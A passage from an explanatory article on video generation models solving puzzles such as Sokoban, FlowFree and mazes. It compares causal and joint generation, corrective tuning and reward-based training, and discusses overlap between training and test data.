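| Sokoban, 5 boxes | 2% | 10% | 37% | 54% |
| FlowFree, 9 × 9 (at most 8 × 8 in training) | 0% | 3% | 32% | 38% |
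| Robot stacking, new layout | 14% | 36% | 4% | 32% |
| Robot Tower of Hanoi, new layout | 16% | 18% | 2% | 14% |

Success on the larger puzzles ranges from almost none to a substantial amount, depending on the order of generation. The FlowFree comparison isn't fair, however, because the joint model's clips were 173 frames long, the length of the longest training video, while the 9 × 9 solutions take 213 frames at the usual pace. The joint model also solved only 1.1% of ordinary FlowFree puzzles, so the fact that it solved none of the larger ones doesn't show a specific failure to generalize.

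The Sokoban comparison is better because the researchers chose puzzles whose solutions fit into the joint model's clips. Even on three-box puzzles, joint generation solved only 11.8%, compared with 54.4% for causal generation, and the larger puzzles extended this difference.

On the robot tasks, the difference is smaller and depends on segment length. Longer segments helped with stacking but barely helped with the Tower of Hanoi, and short segments did worse than joint generation on both. A single robot movement takes about 25 frames, so short segments split it. With 50 tests per task, the difference between 18% and 16% is one solved puzzle.

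### Rules without a visible search

A model that solves five-box puzzles after training on three or fewer can't be replaying a whole stored solution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it has learned transferable rules. That seems right for legal moves, but it's less clear whether the model also searches. With causal generation, the model has the current board as input and only has to produce the next few frames. A learned rule for good next moves could be enough, as it was for the path-finding transformers.

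Two further results favor such a rule. The first comes from a partial version of the compute-scaling test, in which giving each segment 20 denoising steps instead of 5 did not raise the success rate. It went from 79.5% to 79.0% in Sokoban and from 73.0% to 70.0% in FlowFree. The test therefore gave no evidence of a search, although a search could have finished within the first five steps.

The other result concerns 149 positions in Sokoban puzzles where one attempt had gone wrong and another had succeeded. On average, the model chose the successful move with only 44% of new random seeds. These positions were difficult by design, but a model that worked out the consequences of its moves should depend less on the random numbers it starts with.

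Corrective tuning adds a search during training. A program runs the model on training puzzles, finds the first mistake in each failed attempt, returns to a point shortly before it, and has the model retry four times. If a retry succeeds, training adjusts the model to produce the successful move from the random numbers that led to the failed one. This raised the rate at which the model chose successful moves at the 149 points from 44% to 68%. The tuned model generates one solution without backtracking, so the gain is a clear example of amortized computation.

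The same puzzles are easier for a model that can reason at length in text. Claude Opus 5.5, given the first frame and asked for a list of moves, solved all 50 puzzles in a sample of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and 96% of a harder set. The tuned video model, which must also draw every state correctly, solved 90% of the ordinary puzzles and 82% of the harder ones.

### Training with verifiable rewards

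Zhu and colleagues also used a program to check solutions, but rewarded each clip as a whole. They first trained a video model to imitate correct solutions to mazes, FlowFree and Sokoban. The model then produced 16 clips for each puzzle, and training made the higher-scoring clips in each group more likely. For a maze, the reward multiplied a score for connecting start and goal by a score for staying off the walls, so a clip had to do well on both to earn a high reward.

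| Task | After imitation | After more imitation | After training with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 69.0% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | 2.7% | 6.1% |

About half of the improvement on mazes could have come from more imitation. On the other two tasks, the rewards made a bigger relative difference, though most attempts still failed. The method may also help only when the starting model is weak. When Zhang and colleagues applied this type of training to their stronger causal model, its success rate fell from 77.9% to 72.9% on FlowFree and from 83.0% to 80.6% on Sokoban.

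Zhu and colleagues also report an improvement on a broad set of unfamiliar visual tasks, from 26.2% for CogVideoX1.5 to 60.2% for their model. They started with a different model from CogVideoX1.5, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the rewards, the imitation or the original model.

One of their experiments supports the idea that the route forms early. It compared training that adjusted all 20 denoising steps with training that adjusted only the first ten. Maze success was 72.3% in one case and 72.2% in the other. Like corrective tuning, this training compares the attempts before the model is used.

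### Nobody knows which mazes the models have seen

In all these tests, a maze counts as new because the tester has just generated it. But Cai and colleagues note that video models learn from internet-scale data and may do well on whatever resembles it. Outsiders can't check what was in the training data of Veo, Sora and other closed models. Open weights don't solve this problem, because they don't come with a searchable list of the training clips.

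The exact layout of a large maze is very unlikely to have been in the training data. Not counting the choice of start and goal, a maze without loops has more than 500 million possible layouts at 5 × 5, but only 192 at 3 × 3, the smallest size in *MMGR*. Even if the layout is new, the training data could contain thousands of clips of a figure following corridors to a goal. Frozen Lake belongs to a widely used collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning, so recordings of the same elf may well be online.

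This makes it hard to estimate how often a rival mechanism would succeed. In the earlier maze experiments, researchers could check the recordings for familiar routes, but nobody can say which routes, or pieces of routes, were familiar to a pretrained video model. Success in a large random maze can therefore be evidence against exact replay, but it can't show that the model had to work out an unfamiliar kind of route.

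Researchers can miss overlaps between training and test sets even when the data are available. Zhang and colleagues found that, ignoring color, 45% of the Tower of Hanoi layouts in an existing test also appeared in its training set. They replaced the test with one whose layouts never appear in training.

They also trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzle videos. With causal generation, it solved 73.8% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 8.8% for joint generation. On a harder set of rooms that weren't in its training data, the causal version solved 32.8%, and 48.3% after corrective tuning. Pretraining on internet video is therefore not necessary for solving new Sokoban layouts. The published results for four and five boxes come only from the pretrained model, so it isn't known whether the small network can also handle more boxes than it saw in training.
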